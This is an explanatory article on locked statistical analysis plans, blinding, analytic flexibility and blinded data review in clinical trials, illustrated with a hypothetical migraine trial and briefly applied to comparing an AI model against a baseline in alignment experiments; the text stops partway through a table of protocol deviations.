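# Locked statistical analysis plans and blinded data review, in clinical trials and in alignment experiments

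## What is a locked analysis plan, and why is it fixed before the allocation code is opened?

A statistical analysis plan (SAP) describes in technical detail how the people running a clinical trial will analyse the data. They lock it by signing and dating a final version, after which any change leaves a record. In trials of new drugs, they normally do this before anyone on the analysis team learns which patients received the drug. Trial teams often review the data one last time while the treatment groups are still mixed together, to settle questions that nobody foresaw when the trial began.

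The plan is fixed before the code is opened because almost any data set allows several reasonable analyses that give somewhat different answers, and a researcher who can already see those answers is poorly placed to judge which analysis is most reasonable. This problem isn't specific to medicine. It affects anyone who compares two groups and has some choice in how to do it, including people who test whether a training method has made an AI model safer.

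### A trial from protocol to report

Suppose a company has developed a pill to prevent migraines. Its researchers recruit 200 adults with frequent attacks, and a computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups, or arms. One arm takes the new pill every day for twelve weeks, and the other takes a placebo, which looks and tastes the same but contains no drug. Everyone keeps a diary, and the researchers want to know whether the people on the drug have fewer migraine days in the last four weeks.

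Random assignment tends to make the arms alike in age, severity of illness and everything else that might matter, including factors that nobody has measured. Because chance alone decides who goes into which arm, a statistician can also calculate how large a difference between the arms chance would usually produce.

The other main safeguard is blinding. *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is the standard guidance on both. It is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) edition of a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common requirements. E9 recommends the double-blind design, in which neither the participants nor the staff who treat and assess them know who is in which arm. The pills reach the clinic already packed and labelled with only a participant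 number and a treatment period. If the labels also had a code letter for each of the two arms, anyone who learned one participant's treatment could work out everyone else's.

The allocation code is the list that links participant numbers to arms. The trial's sponsor (here the company) or an independent party keeps it somewhere secure. A doctor may look up a single patient's treatment when the patient's care depends on it, and the trial team must then report the lookup. Small details of the trial's design can also reveal part of the code. Many trials randomise in blocks, so that, for example, two of every four people who join get the drug and two get the placebo. A doctor who knows the block length and has guessed three of the four treatments from side effects can work out the fourth, so E9 tells sponsors to leave the block length out of documents that the clinic will read.

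Unblinding the analysis team means giving it access to the allocation code. This happens very late in a trial because knowing the treatment arms can introduce bias at many stages. The FDA guideline's list of these stages includes recruitment, care, the assessment of outcomes, the handling of people who withdrew, and the exclusion of data from the analysis. Blinding is meant to last "until all such opportunities for bias have passed", including the last two on the list, which are part of the statisticians' work.

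Two documents govern what the statisticians do. The team writes the protocol before the trial begins, setting out the aims, the design, the conduct and the main features of the analysis. For the migraine trial, it might specify a comparison of the average number of migraine days in weeks nine to twelve. The statistical analysis plan (SAP) fills in the details the protocol leaves open, such as how to count a diary with missing days, which statistical model to fit, and whether a participant who dropped out after a week belongs to the analysis set (the participants whose data enter a given analysis).

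1. The team writes the protocol and has the responsible people approve it.
2. Recruitment starts, and each new participant receives the next assignment on the randomisation list.
3. The last participant makes the last visit, which ends the collection of data.
4. The team holds a blinded data review. It inspects the pooled data, meaning the data from both arms together with no arm labels, and adjusts the plan where the data demand it.
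5. The responsible people sign and date the final SAP.
6. The data managers lock the database, so that nobody can change an entry without a formal procedure.
7. The holder of the allocation code releases it to the analysis team.
8. The statisticians run the analysis that the plan prescribes.
9. The team writes the report, including any departures from the plan and the reasons for them.

Steps 5 and 6 could happen in either order, as long as both come before step 7. Under a separate ICH guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), sponsors should restrict edit access to the data before they unblind the trial, and should record who learned the allocation, when, and why. After unblinding, changes to the data or departures from the planned analysis should occur only in exceptional circumstances, and the trial report should list each change or departure.

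### The rule and its two dates

E9's central rule is that the SAP "should be finalized before breaking the blind". Until then, the trial team may revise the plan in light of the blinded review. The team should also keep formal records of when it finalised the plan and when it broke the blind.

The first half of the rule would be hard to enforce without the second. An outsider cannot know what a statistician had in mind when she chose a model, but can check whether the plan was signed before the code was released. If it was, then whatever her reasons were, she did not officially have the results by arm when she made the choice. The dates do not protect against someone who guessed the arms from side effects or secretly looked at the code.

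The FDA text of E9 also requires a formal protocol amendment if the blinded review leads the team to change a principal feature of the analysis. For smaller changes, updating the SAP is enough. Only analyses set out in the protocol or its amendments can count as confirmatory, meaning that they test a claim by a method fixed in advance. All others are exploratory searches for new claims, which later trials can then test. Exploratory work is allowed and even expected after unblinding, provided that the report keeps it strictly separate from the planned work. E9 calls changing the primary variable (the one outcome that decides the trial) after unblinding "almost always" unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

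Such a change can be as small as a different cut-off. The migraine team may want to report how many people "responded" to the pill, and doctors could defend defining a response as either 50% or 30% fewer migraine days than before. But one definition will usually make the drug look better, and a team that has seen the results by arm can tell which. E9 therefore recommends setting such criteria in the protocol.

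The guideline is not law. The FDA's edition carries a notice that it does not bind the agency or the public, and a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. But a company that hopes to sell its drug has strong reasons to follow the guideline.

### How looking at the results first raises the error rate

Suppose the migraine pill does nothing. The two arms will probably still differ a little, because two groups of 100 people rarely have exactly the same number of headaches. A significance test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. When a drug has no effect, they therefore run a 5% risk of concluding that it has one, which is called a Type I error.

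That 5% applies to one test. The diaries and questionnaires of the migraine trial would probably yield several outcomes: migraine days, average pain, doses of ordinary painkillers, days off work, a score for quality of life. If the team tests all five, and if the five are independent of one another, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all five find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times:

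0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.774 ≈ 0.226, or about 23%.

If a treatment has no effect, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests gives a p-value below 0.05 is 40%, and with fourteen tests it is just over half. A reader who is told only about the significant outcome can't tell that the chance of a false positive was several times higher than 5%. This is one reason the ICH E9 guideline recommends that a trial generally have a single primary variable.

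The five outcomes of a real trial would not be independent. People with many migraine days also take more painkillers and miss more work, so if chance puts more of the patients who would have done better anyway in the drug arm, several outcomes will favor the drug together. False positives therefore tend to occur in the same trials. If the five outcomes were copies of one another, the five tests would amount to one and the risk of a false positive would stay at 5%. For real outcomes, the risk is somewhere between 5% and 23%.

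Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to estimate how much a free choice of analysis raises the false-positive rate. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples of two groups of 20 with no true difference between them, analysed each sample in several ways, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant. With two outcome measures correlated at 0.5, and a free choice between testing either one or their average, the false-positive rate was 9.5%. This is lower than the 14.3% expected from three independent tests, because the tests are correlated, but still nearly double the nominal 5%.

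They were mainly interested in what happens when a researcher leaves several such choices open at once, and they modelled four that are common in experimental psychology.

| Choice left open until the results are in | False-positive rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to stop at 20 people per group or, if the result is not significant, add 10 more and test again | 7.7% |
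| Whether to adjust for gender, or to look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions, and which | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

No single row in the upper part of the table looks alarming, but a researcher who has all four freedoms is more likely than not to find a significant effect where none exists. Requiring a p-value below 0.01 offers less protection than one might hope, since the false-positive rate for that researcher is still 21.5%.

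To show that the problem also arises in real data, not just simulations, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment with an impossible conclusion. In the first version of their report, 20 students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth, with a p-value of 0.040. These statements were all true, but a fuller version printed afterwards added that there had been 34 students and a third song, that the experimenters had checked the results after every ten participants or so, and that they had collected about a dozen measures. The effect appeared only after they adjusted for one of those measures, the age of the participant's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

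The safest reading of the 61% is that it shows how far ordinary choices can push the error rate, not what the actual rate is in any field. It describes a researcher who uses all four freedoms to the full on small samples, and a simulation cannot establish how many researchers do that. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles quoted Simmons and colleagues' paper as if it pointed to a high rate of false positives in the published literature, a claim that would need different evidence. Simmons and colleagues, however, thought their figures might be too low for someone who uses such freedoms, because they had left out many others, such as excluding some of the participants. They also cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to having decided when to stop collecting data after looking at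 the results.

This can happen in good faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the wish for a result. They checked how roughly 30 psychology articles handled implausibly quick reactions, and found that "too fast" could mean under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, the fastest 2.5%, or more than two standard deviations from the mean. Each rule is defensible. A researcher who tries two of them and finds that one gives a clearer result can sincerely believe that it is the better rule, because a better rule should give a clearer result. The freedom to choose among such defensible analyses is called analytic flexibility, and one complete set of choices is called a specification.

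Simmons and colleagues considered leaving the flexibility alone and correcting for it with a stricter threshold, as statisticians do when they run several tests. They rejected this because the correction depends on how many analyses were possible, and the choices are too numerous and vague to count. Instead, they mostly recommended disclosure, asking authors to list every measure and condition and to show the result with and without exclusions and adjustments. The only thing they wanted researchers to fix beforehand was the rule for ending data collection. A trial with a locked plan fixes much more in advance, which makes correction possible again, because the plan contains a finite list of tests and can specify how to adjust for their number.

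### A single analysis can still depend on the data

Disclosure relies on researchers to report the alternative analyses they tried, so it can miss a choice that was influenced by the data. Many researchers will truthfully say they tried no alternatives, because they looked at the data, decided which analysis was sensible, and ran it once.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this reply is not enough. Write *y* for the data and φ for the specification: which cases to exclude, how to code the variables, and which comparison to make. The result of a test is then T(*y*; φ). If the researcher fixed φ in advance, the p-value is valid. If the researcher computed T for many different φ and reported the best, which is called fishing, everyone agrees that the p-value is worthless. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead run a single test, T(*y*; φ(*y*)),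 in which φ depends on the data. Had the data come out differently, the same researcher would have made different choices, for equally good reasons.

Suppose the statistician in the migraine trial, with the allocation code open, graphs all five outcomes by arm, sees that days off work show the largest gap relative to their scatter, and tests only that outcome. Although she runs one test, choosing the outcome from the graph has the same effect on her false-positive rate as testing all five. If the pill does nothing, her p-value will fall below 0.05 whenever at least one of the five would have, which is again 23% of trials if the outcomes are independent. Seeing the data first can raise the false-positive rate even when there is only one outcome. A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction only, and if she picks the direction after seeing which arm is ahead, a nominal 5% rate becomes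 10%. Under E9, trial teams should therefore justify one-sided tests beforehand.

A p-value describes how often a result this extreme would turn up over many imaginary repetitions of the study. Calculating it requires knowing what the researchers would have done in each repetition, with data they never saw. It may seem unfair to hold those hypothetical choices against them. Gelman and Loken grant that there is something paradoxical in doing so, but attribute the paradox to the p-value itself.

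Their evidence that φ changes with the data is indirect. They compare two papers on how the menstrual cycle affects behaviour, both published in the same psychology journal in 2013. Beall and Tracy found that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy reported an effect in women generally, while Durante and colleagues reported one that ran in opposite directions for single and married women. Each team found significance using its own rules, which neither had registered in advance.

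Beall and Tracy objected that they had set out to test one hypothesis derived from earlier work, and that their choice of days was standard in the field. Gelman and Loken accepted that this had been their aim, but replied that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. An effect for red alone would have fitted the theory, as would an effect for pink alone, or one in students but not in older women. In response to the assurance that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data, they asked why the researchers had not written it down beforehand.

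They have more sympathy with another defence, that a paper should report what the researchers found and not merely what they expected to find. They accept this, but say that anyone who uses this defence must give up the argument that the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They also concede that the problem shrinks when true effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Many drug trials have good measurements and hundreds of patients, but the effects they look for are often modest, so the problem still applies to them.

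Nobody can prove what Beall and Tracy would have done with other data, so disputes of this kind tend to end with assurances that settle nothing. A locked plan makes those assurances unnecessary, because φ is written down and dated. The migraine trial shows why the plan must be fixed before the allocation code is opened. With pooled data, the statistician can see that three diaries record a headache on every one of the last 28 days, and she can decide whether to believe them without knowing whether dropping those three people would make the drug look better or worse. Once the code is open, she can find out, and she has no reliable way of keeping that knowledge out of her decision.

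### Conditions and metrics in an alignment experiment

An alignment experiment tests whether an AI model behaves as intended, or whether some method makes it do so. Suppose researchers have trained a language model to admit its mistakes and want to know whether the training worked. They ask the trained model and a baseline, the same model before that training, the same 500 questions, and a grader marks each answer as candid or evasive. The two models are the conditions of the experiment, which correspond to a trial's arms. The individual answers, or model runs, correspond to the participants. The metric, here the share of candid answers, corresponds to the outcome, and the list of which answer came from which model corresponds to the allocation code.

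## What must an analysis plan say to leave no choices open?

A signed and dated plan restricts the analysis only as far as it is specific. Suppose the migraine team locks a plan to compare migraine days between the arms "with a suitable test". After unblinding, the statistician can fish for a result (also called p-hacking) by trying six suitable tests and reporting the most favourable, and still truthfully state that she followed the plan. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (Kahan, Forbes and Cro, 2020) describes such incomplete plans as common in clinical trials.

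### The contents of a plan

Gamble, Krishan and colleagues looked for existing guidance on what a SAP should contain and found none (*Guidelines for the Content of Statistical Analysis Plans in Clinical Trials*, 2017). They wrote to 39 funders and regulators. Of the 28 that replied, 21 had no guidance or recommendations, and the others pointed to E9 or to general rules of good practice.

They therefore drew up their own list using a Delphi survey, in which experts score proposals separately, see how everyone else scored them, and may then revise their own scores. The experts rated 89 possible items from 1 to 9 for importance and suggested 21 more, for a total of 110. An item passed if at least 70% rated it critical (7 to 9) and fewer than 15% rated it unimportant (1 to 3). After two rounds, 46 items had passed and one had failed. A panel of 12 then met to settle the other 63. They added 17,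 dropped 29, and decided that the last 17 could go in other trial documents if the plan included references to them. Fifty-one statisticians reviewed the draft, and it was tried out in five trials. Merging some overlapping items left a final list of 55.

Of the 54 people who completed both rounds, 40 were statisticians at British trials units and one was a regulator. The list therefore records what practising trial statisticians consider essential in a plan. This procedure does not show that plans which follow the list lead to less biased results.

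| Part of the plan | Items | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative information | 11 | Registration number, versions of plan and protocol, revisions with reasons, contributors, signatures |
| Introduction | 2 | Background and objectives |
| Study methods | 9 | Design, randomisation, sample size, early looks at the results, timing of measurements |
| Statistical principles | 8 | Significance level, correction for multiple tests, adherence to treatment, analysis sets |
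| Trial population | 8 | Eligibility, recruitment, withdrawals, characteristics at the start |
| Analysis | 17 | Outcomes, model, covariates, subgroups, sensitivity analyses, missing data, harms, software |

Most of this also applies outside drug trials. Hiemstra, Keus and colleagues (2019), in *DEBATE-statistical analysis plans for observational studies*, applied the list to a study of intensive-care patients in which nobody assigned treatments. They judged that 30 of its 32 numbered headings still applied. The exceptions were randomisation and adherence to the treatment.

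A plan should name the primary outcome and give its timing, its units, and any calculation that turns the raw entries into the final number. For example, "migraine days in weeks nine to twelve" is ambiguous because a headache that starts at 11 p.m. and ends at 2 a.m. could count as one migraine day or two.

The plan must define the analysis set just as precisely. An intention-to-treat analysis includes all randomised participants in their assigned arms, whether or not they took the treatment. A per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the protocol. If the plan doesn't specify which to use, the team can run both and report the more favourable result.

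The plan must also specify the statistical model, which is the equation that relates the outcome to the treatment, and its covariates. Covariates are characteristics, such as age or earlier migraine days, that the model accounts for to make the comparison between arms more precise. The list of 55 has no separate entry for outliers, but a plan still needs a rule for them. The migraine team might keep every count from 0 to 28, however odd, and correct an entry only if it differs from the paper diary.

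If the team will test several outcomes, the plan must specify how to control the Type I error rate. Under the Bonferroni correction, the team divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With five outcomes, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.01. If the outcomes are independent, this lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 23% to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Hiemstra and colleagues warn that the correction can be too strict when outcomes are correlated. Alternatively, the plan can list the outcomes in a fixed order. The team then tests each at the 5% level and stops at the first that is not significant, which also keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

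The plan should also give exact cut-offs for subgroups, since "younger patients" could mean under 30, 40 or 50. It should name the sensitivity analyses, which repeat the main analysis under different assumptions. Many statisticians add result tables with every row and heading in place but no numbers. Drawing up these tables forces them to settle small matters, such as which total a percentage refers to. The tables also ensure that omitting an outcome with a disappointing result would leave a gap in the report.

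### The five points of Pre-SPEC

A team can write something under every heading of an analysis plan and still leave itself many choices about how to analyse the data. Kahan and colleagues therefore proposed the Pre-SPEC framework for designing the analysis of the primary outcome so that nobody can p-hack it.

1. **Pre**-specify the analysis before recruitment begins. This is much earlier than E9's deadline for the SAP, because readers usually can't verify that an analysis written during the trial owed nothing to the data. The framework asks only for the primary analysis this early, in the protocol, and not for a complete SAP.
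2. Specify a **single** primary analysis. The team may plan others, provided that it labels them as sensitivity or supplementary analyses.
3. **Plan** each aspect. At a minimum, these are the analysis set, the statistical model, the covariates and the handling of missing data.
4. Give **enough** detail for a third party to run the analysis alone.
5. Make **choices** deterministically. If part of the analysis will depend on the data, the plan must contain a rule that leads any two people to the same choice.

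The fourth point is the most demanding. To check that a plan meets it, Kahan and colleagues suggest that the statistician write the analysis code in advance and run it on invented data. If she cannot write the code, the plan is probably still too vague. Stevens, Dolley and colleagues (2023), in *A template for the authoring of statistical analysis plans*, propose a similar test, in which several statisticians given only the data and the plan should do much the same analyses and, ideally, get the same results. They also recommend writing the SAP alongside the protocol, because settling the analysis often exposes design flaws while there is still time to fix them.

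Kahan and colleagues illustrate the framework with a paragraph from a trial protocol that leaves several choices open. The team wrote it before recruitment, and it names the analysis set, a type of model and the twelve-week endpoint. But it does not cover missing data, and the model it names can take several forms. Some covariates stay in the model only if they prove significant or "quasi-significant", a term the paragraph never defines, and the team may transform the outcome if the data seem to require it.

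Their rewritten version fixes the form of the model and adds two lines of code. It removes the two data-dependent choices instead of making them precise. The covariates were used to balance the arms at randomisation, and leaving them out can make confidence intervals and p-values wrong, so they belong in the model whatever the data show. Transforming the outcome was probably unnecessary, because models of this kind usually tolerate data with an awkward distribution. The case for Pre-SPEC rests on reasoning and examples like this one. Kahan and colleagues did not compare trials that used it with trials that did not.

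### Which effect is the trial estimating?

A plan that any statistician could run may still be unclear about what its result means. In the migraine trial, some people will stop taking the pill because it makes them sick, and others will start a second medicine. The plan has to specify how to handle their data, because that choice determines which question the trial answers.

ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1), defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome for each patient, and the summary that compares the arms, such as a difference in means. It must also account for intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment, such as stopping the drug or death, that change what a measurement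 means or prevent it from existing. A lost diary is missing data rather than an intercurrent event, because its entries would have been useful but are unavailable.

ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to a participant who stops the pill in week six, they look like this:

| Strategy | What the analysis uses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The diary for weeks nine to twelve as it stands | How much does it help to prescribe the pill, given that some people will stop? |
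| Hypothetical | An estimate of what the diary would have shown without stopping | How much would the pill help if everyone kept taking it? |
| Composite | A score that counts stopping as a failure | How many people both stay on the pill and improve? |
| While on treatment | The diary up to week six | How much does the pill help for as long as people take it? |
| Principal stratum | Only people who would tolerate the pill if they were given it | How much does the pill help those who can tolerate it? |

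Suppose 20 of the 100 people on the drug stop early because of nausea but keep filling in their diaries. In the last four weeks, the 80 who kept taking the pill average 5 migraine days, the 20 who stopped average 9, and the placebo arm averages 9. Under the treatment policy strategy, the average for the drug arm is (80 × 5 + 20 × 9) / 100 = 5.8, so the drug prevents 3.2 migraine days. Under a hypothetical strategy, the team might assume that the 20 would also have averaged 5 if they had continued, in which case the drug prevents 4. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the pill needs the 3.2, because some of her patients will stop too. The 4 is closer to what the drug does when people take it, but it depends on an assumption that nobody can check. ICH also doubts that regulators have much use for a scenario in which people made ill by a drug keep taking it. A scenario in which patients had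 no access to additional medicines may be of more interest.

The principal stratum strategy needs strong assumptions to identify which people in the placebo arm the drug would have made sick, because nobody can observe this directly. Comparing the people who kept taking the pill with those who kept taking the placebo is an easy mistake to make. The two groups may differ, because the placebo group still includes people whom the drug would have made sick.

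A familiar label can obscure which question a trial has answered. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) discusses a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab whose investigators reported an intention-to-treat analysis but treated all measurements taken after patients stopped the drug or needed emergency treatment as missing. Their model implicitly filled the gaps with the values it predicted for patients who continued without emergency treatment. The published figure was therefore an estimate of the drug's effect in the hypothetical case where no patient stopped it or needed emergency treatment. Readers who didn't know how the model worked would probably have taken it as the effect regardless of whether those events occurred.

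How much freedom trials should have here is still in dispute. Troxel and colleagues proposed that journals print only treatment-policy results in the main body of a paper and move all others to the supplement. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) call that view narrow in their reply, *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*. Three of its five authors work for drug companies, which may prefer an estimand that leaves out the patients who stopped treatment. Still, the dupilumab question is reasonable, and a supplement is a poor place for the answer if patients want to know it. Treatment policy needs few assumptions when most people stay in the trial to the end, so it is a sensible default where a plan gives no strong reason for another choice.

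The framework leaves some questions open. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials Topics requiring clarification* (2025), Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, from an industry-sponsored working group, asked ICH to clarify whether an "analysis set" is only a set of participants or also a selection of their measurements. Until ICH answers, a careful plan should specify both the participants and the measurements. They also report that some regulators have asked for new estimands after the trial and given them more weight than the agreed ones. These reports come from companies and include no numbers, but they suggest that regulators, as well as sponsors, can change the question late.

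### Three vague sentences, rewritten

Suppose the migraine team has chosen the treatment policy strategy and the computer randomised people separately within each of four clinics. The draft plan contains three sentences that are easy to write.

The first is "We will use parametric or non-parametric methods as appropriate." Parametric methods assume that the data follow a certain kind of distribution, while many non-parametric ones use only the ranking of the values. The two can disagree about whether a result is significant, and the sentence doesn't say who decides what is appropriate, or when. A rule without that gap would be:

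> The primary analysis is a linear regression of migraine days in weeks nine to twelve on treatment arm. We report the difference in mean migraine days with a 95% confidence interval and a two-sided p-value. We call the difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. We use this method whatever the distribution of the data.

"The analysis will be adjusted for important covariates" leaves even more choices open. If each of five candidate covariates can be included or left out, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible models, and the choice of entering age in years or in bands adds more.

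> Besides treatment arm, the regression contains exactly two covariates: migraine days in the four weeks before randomisation, as a number, and clinic, as a category with four levels. Both stay in the model whatever their p-values.

The last sentence, "Missing data will be imputed", means only that the team will fill the gaps with estimated values. In multiple imputation, the team fills them in several times with some random variation, analyses each completed data set and combines the results. The plan has to specify which information the estimates draw on, how many data sets to create and how to combine the results.

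> If a participant completed at least 14 of the 28 diary days in a four-week period, we divide migraine days by completed days and multiply by 28. Otherwise we treat the count for that period as missing. We impute missing counts by chained equations, separately in each arm, using linear regression on the counts for the other periods, the count before randomisation, clinic, and whether the participant had stopped the pill. We run 20 cycles, create 50 data sets with random seed 2718, and combine the results by Rubin's rules.

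Chained equations estimate each incomplete variable from the others in turn, and Rubin's rules average the 50 results and widen the confidence interval more when the results differ more. People who stopped the pill probably did worse than those who continued, so the rule takes account of whether someone stopped. ICH suggests estimating their missing values from others who stopped but kept reporting. For a sensitivity analysis, the team could increase every imputed count in the drug arm by one migraine day at a time until the result is no longer significant. If that takes an implausibly large number of days, the missing diaries are unlikely to have produced the finding.

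A plan that specifies a random seed also needs to give the name and version of the software, because two statistical packages can draw different random numbers from the same seed.

### Rules in place of fixed choices

When the best method depends on something nobody knows at the start, such as how many diaries will be incomplete, the plan can contain a decision rule. For example, Kahan and colleagues suggest using multiple imputation if more than 5% of the outcome data are missing, and otherwise analysing only the participants with complete data. The 5% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the team can't change it after seeing which method gives the better result.

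In Gelman and Loken's notation, such a rule is φ(*y*) written down in advance. The specification still depends on the data, but everyone knows how. Writing the rule down removes the researcher's discretion without guaranteeing a 5% error rate. For example, a plan might say "Test migraine days; if the result is not significant, test average pain and report that instead." Any two people would apply this rule in the same way, but if the outcomes are independent and the pill does nothing, it produces a false positive in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of trials.

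Kahan and colleagues give less obvious examples, such as stepwise selection, in which software adds or removes covariates according to their p-values and then calculates the final p-value as if the surviving model had been the only candidate. The procedure is entirely mechanical but can still give wrong standard errors. They advise caution with all such rules and note that many trials don't need any, because a single method will often work under mild assumptions. A team that wants such a rule can check it before locking the plan by simulating thousands of trials of a drug with no effect, applying the rule to each, and counting the false positives.

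### Versions, dates and public access

No set of rules covers everything. If a team no longer considers its planned analysis appropriate, Kahan and colleagues want it to change the analysis, and to document and explain the change. In the template by Stevens and colleagues, the team gives every new version of the SAP a number and a date, and records who made the changes, a summary of them, and the reasons. The team also estimates how many weeks remained until the first interim analysis, a planned look at the results before the trial ends, because a change made after such a look deserves more suspicion. In their sample entry, a team added a logarithmic transformation after noticing, while the assignment was still blinded, that its primary outcome was heavily skewed.

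The same template includes a riskier clause, under which the SAP prevails wherever it differs from the protocol. This is convenient because a SAP is easier to update, but it could allow a late SAP to override the protocol that outsiders approved. E9's rule on protocol amendments limits this, and ICH extends that rule to most changes to the estimand. In the final report, the team should also state whether it planned each analysis from the start, introduced it while the trial was blinded, or added it after unblinding.

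Readers can check any of this only if they can see the plan. Many medical journals endorse the SPIRIT checklist for protocols and the CONSORT checklist for reports of finished trials, and the same group updated both in 2025 after a survey of 317 people. In *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) ask trial teams to state in the protocol where people can find the SAP, and where and how they will be able to get the statistical code. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask for the same information in the final report, along with any analyses the team had not specified in advance and the reasons for them.

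The SPIRIT checklist requires a version date for the protocol but not for the SAP, so a team could comply by linking only to the last version of the SAP. Readers also need the earlier versions to see what changed and whether it changed before unblinding.

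## What can a trial team inspect and change during a blinded data review?

The blinded data review, held between the last participant's last visit and unblinding, usually produces the final version of the SAP. The review is for finishing the planned analysis, not designing a new one. The team can inspect everything except which participant was in which arm, and its decisions usually don't bias the result because nobody can tell which arm they favour.

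### From the data freeze to the signatures

The statistician starts from a freeze, a copy of the database as it stands on one day. Under Warwick Clinical Trials Unit's *Statistical Considerations* (2026), a procedure for a British university's trials, she searches the copy for impossible values, outliers and missing values, and sends queries to the trial team. The team corrects the live database, and she then takes a fresh copy.

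From that copy she prepares pooled tables and listings, none of which shows the treatment arm. A listing has one line for each participant or event. For the migraine trial, she might produce a histogram of migraine days in weeks nine to twelve for all 200 people, a table of completed diary days, a list of the most extreme counts, and a list of everyone who withdrew, with dates.

E9 doesn't specify who should attend the review. The decisions require at least the statistician, a data manager who knows how the entries were recorded, a doctor who can judge whether a value is medically plausible, and the trial manager, who knows what went wrong at the clinics. All of them must still be blinded.

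The trial team also reviews protocol deviations, which are any departures from the protocol, from a late visit to a wrong pill. The list of deviations usually gives the participant number, the date, a description, a category (such as a visit outside the permitted dates) and a grade, often "minor" or "major". The grade doesn't settle whether the participant stays in the analysis. For example, an invalid consent form is a serious failure towards the participant, but it doesn't make her headache diary less accurate.

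For each decision, the minutes should record what the team saw, what it decided and why, and which document has to change. The responsible people then sign the revised plan. In Warwick Clinical Trials Unit's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2026), the trial statistician drafts the plan, the chief investigator (who leads the trial) reviews it with other team members, and then an independent statistician reviews it. They can approve it on a form, by email from a professional account, or in the minutes of a meeting. The team files every signed version and marks the older ones as superseded. At Edinburgh's trials unit, ECTU's *Statistical Analysis Plans* (2026) now requires staff to file evidence that the chief investigator reviewed the plan.

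### What the team may decide

Section 7.1 of the FDA edition of E9 gives five examples of what a blinded review can cover.

During the review, the team decides which participants or measurements to exclude from each analysis set. Some problems are hard to predict, so the team may leave the details until the review if the protocol includes a statement to that effect. Before unblinding, the team must define and document the reasons for excluding anyone from the per-protocol set.

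**Transformations.** If a few people have very high counts of migraine days, the statistician may consider analysing the logarithm or square root of the counts. E9 recommends making this choice at the design stage, using data from earlier trials, and favouring a scale doctors can interpret.

**Outliers.** A statistical definition of an outlier is always somewhat arbitrary, so a medical reason strengthens the case for calling a value an outlier. The rule for handling outliers must not favour either arm in advance. If the protocol contained no such rule, the team should run one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes the outliers or reduces their influence, and discuss any difference between the results.

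**Covariates.** The team may add important covariates that other recent research has identified. If a study published during the migraine trial shows that poor sleep predicts more migraine days, the team could add a sleep score that it recorded before randomisation. A sleep score from week eight would be a bad covariate, because the pill may have affected it.

The team may reconsider whether to use parametric or non-parametric methods after seeing the pooled distribution. E9 calls for an estimate of the size of the effect with a confidence interval, not only a significance test.

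E9 also lets the team refine its handling of missing data and decide whether to combine small clinics. By the end of the review or soon after, the team should have full plans for every part of the analysis, including the layout of the tables.

This list leaves many decisions to the review. A team that followed the advice of Kahan and colleagues would settle nearly all of them for the primary outcome before recruiting anyone, and would use the review mainly for unforeseen problems. That seems better, because every choice left until the review depends on the blinding having held for the whole trial.

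### Protocol amendment or revised SAP

E9 requires an amendment only for changes to the principal features stated in the protocol, so whether a change needs an amendment depends on what the protocol contains. The people responsible for the trial must approve any amendment.

In the migraine trial, the protocol specifies a comparison of average migraine days among everyone randomised. Analysing the logarithm of migraine days, or making the per-protocol set the main analysis set, would change that comparison and need a protocol amendment. The team could change the SAP alone to clarify how to count half-completed diary days or to add a rule for obvious typing errors. A vague protocol makes late changes easier because fewer of them require an amendment, which is another reason to describe the primary analysis fully in the protocol.

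The Warwick unit makes a similar distinction after the SAP is signed. The signatories review it again only if there are "major amendments". The procedure doesn't define "major", so a cautious team would treat any change to the primary analysis as major.

### Twelve deviations in the migraine trial

Suppose that nearly everyone in the migraine trial took the pills as instructed, and the listing contains only 12 deviations. The draft SAP defines two analysis sets. The full analysis set, which is as close as possible to everyone randomised, leaves out only people who never took a pill and people who did not meet an entry criterion. The per-protocol set also leaves out anyone who

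- took less than 80% of the 84 pills,
- completed fewer than 14 of the last 28 diary days,
- took another drug to prevent migraines, or
- received a pack with the wrong number.

The statistician has removed migraine counts and side effects from the listing so that nobody can guess a participant's arm or see whether an exclusion would remove a good or bad result.

| No. | Participant | Deviation | Decision | Full set | Per-protocol set |
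|---|---|---|---|---|---|
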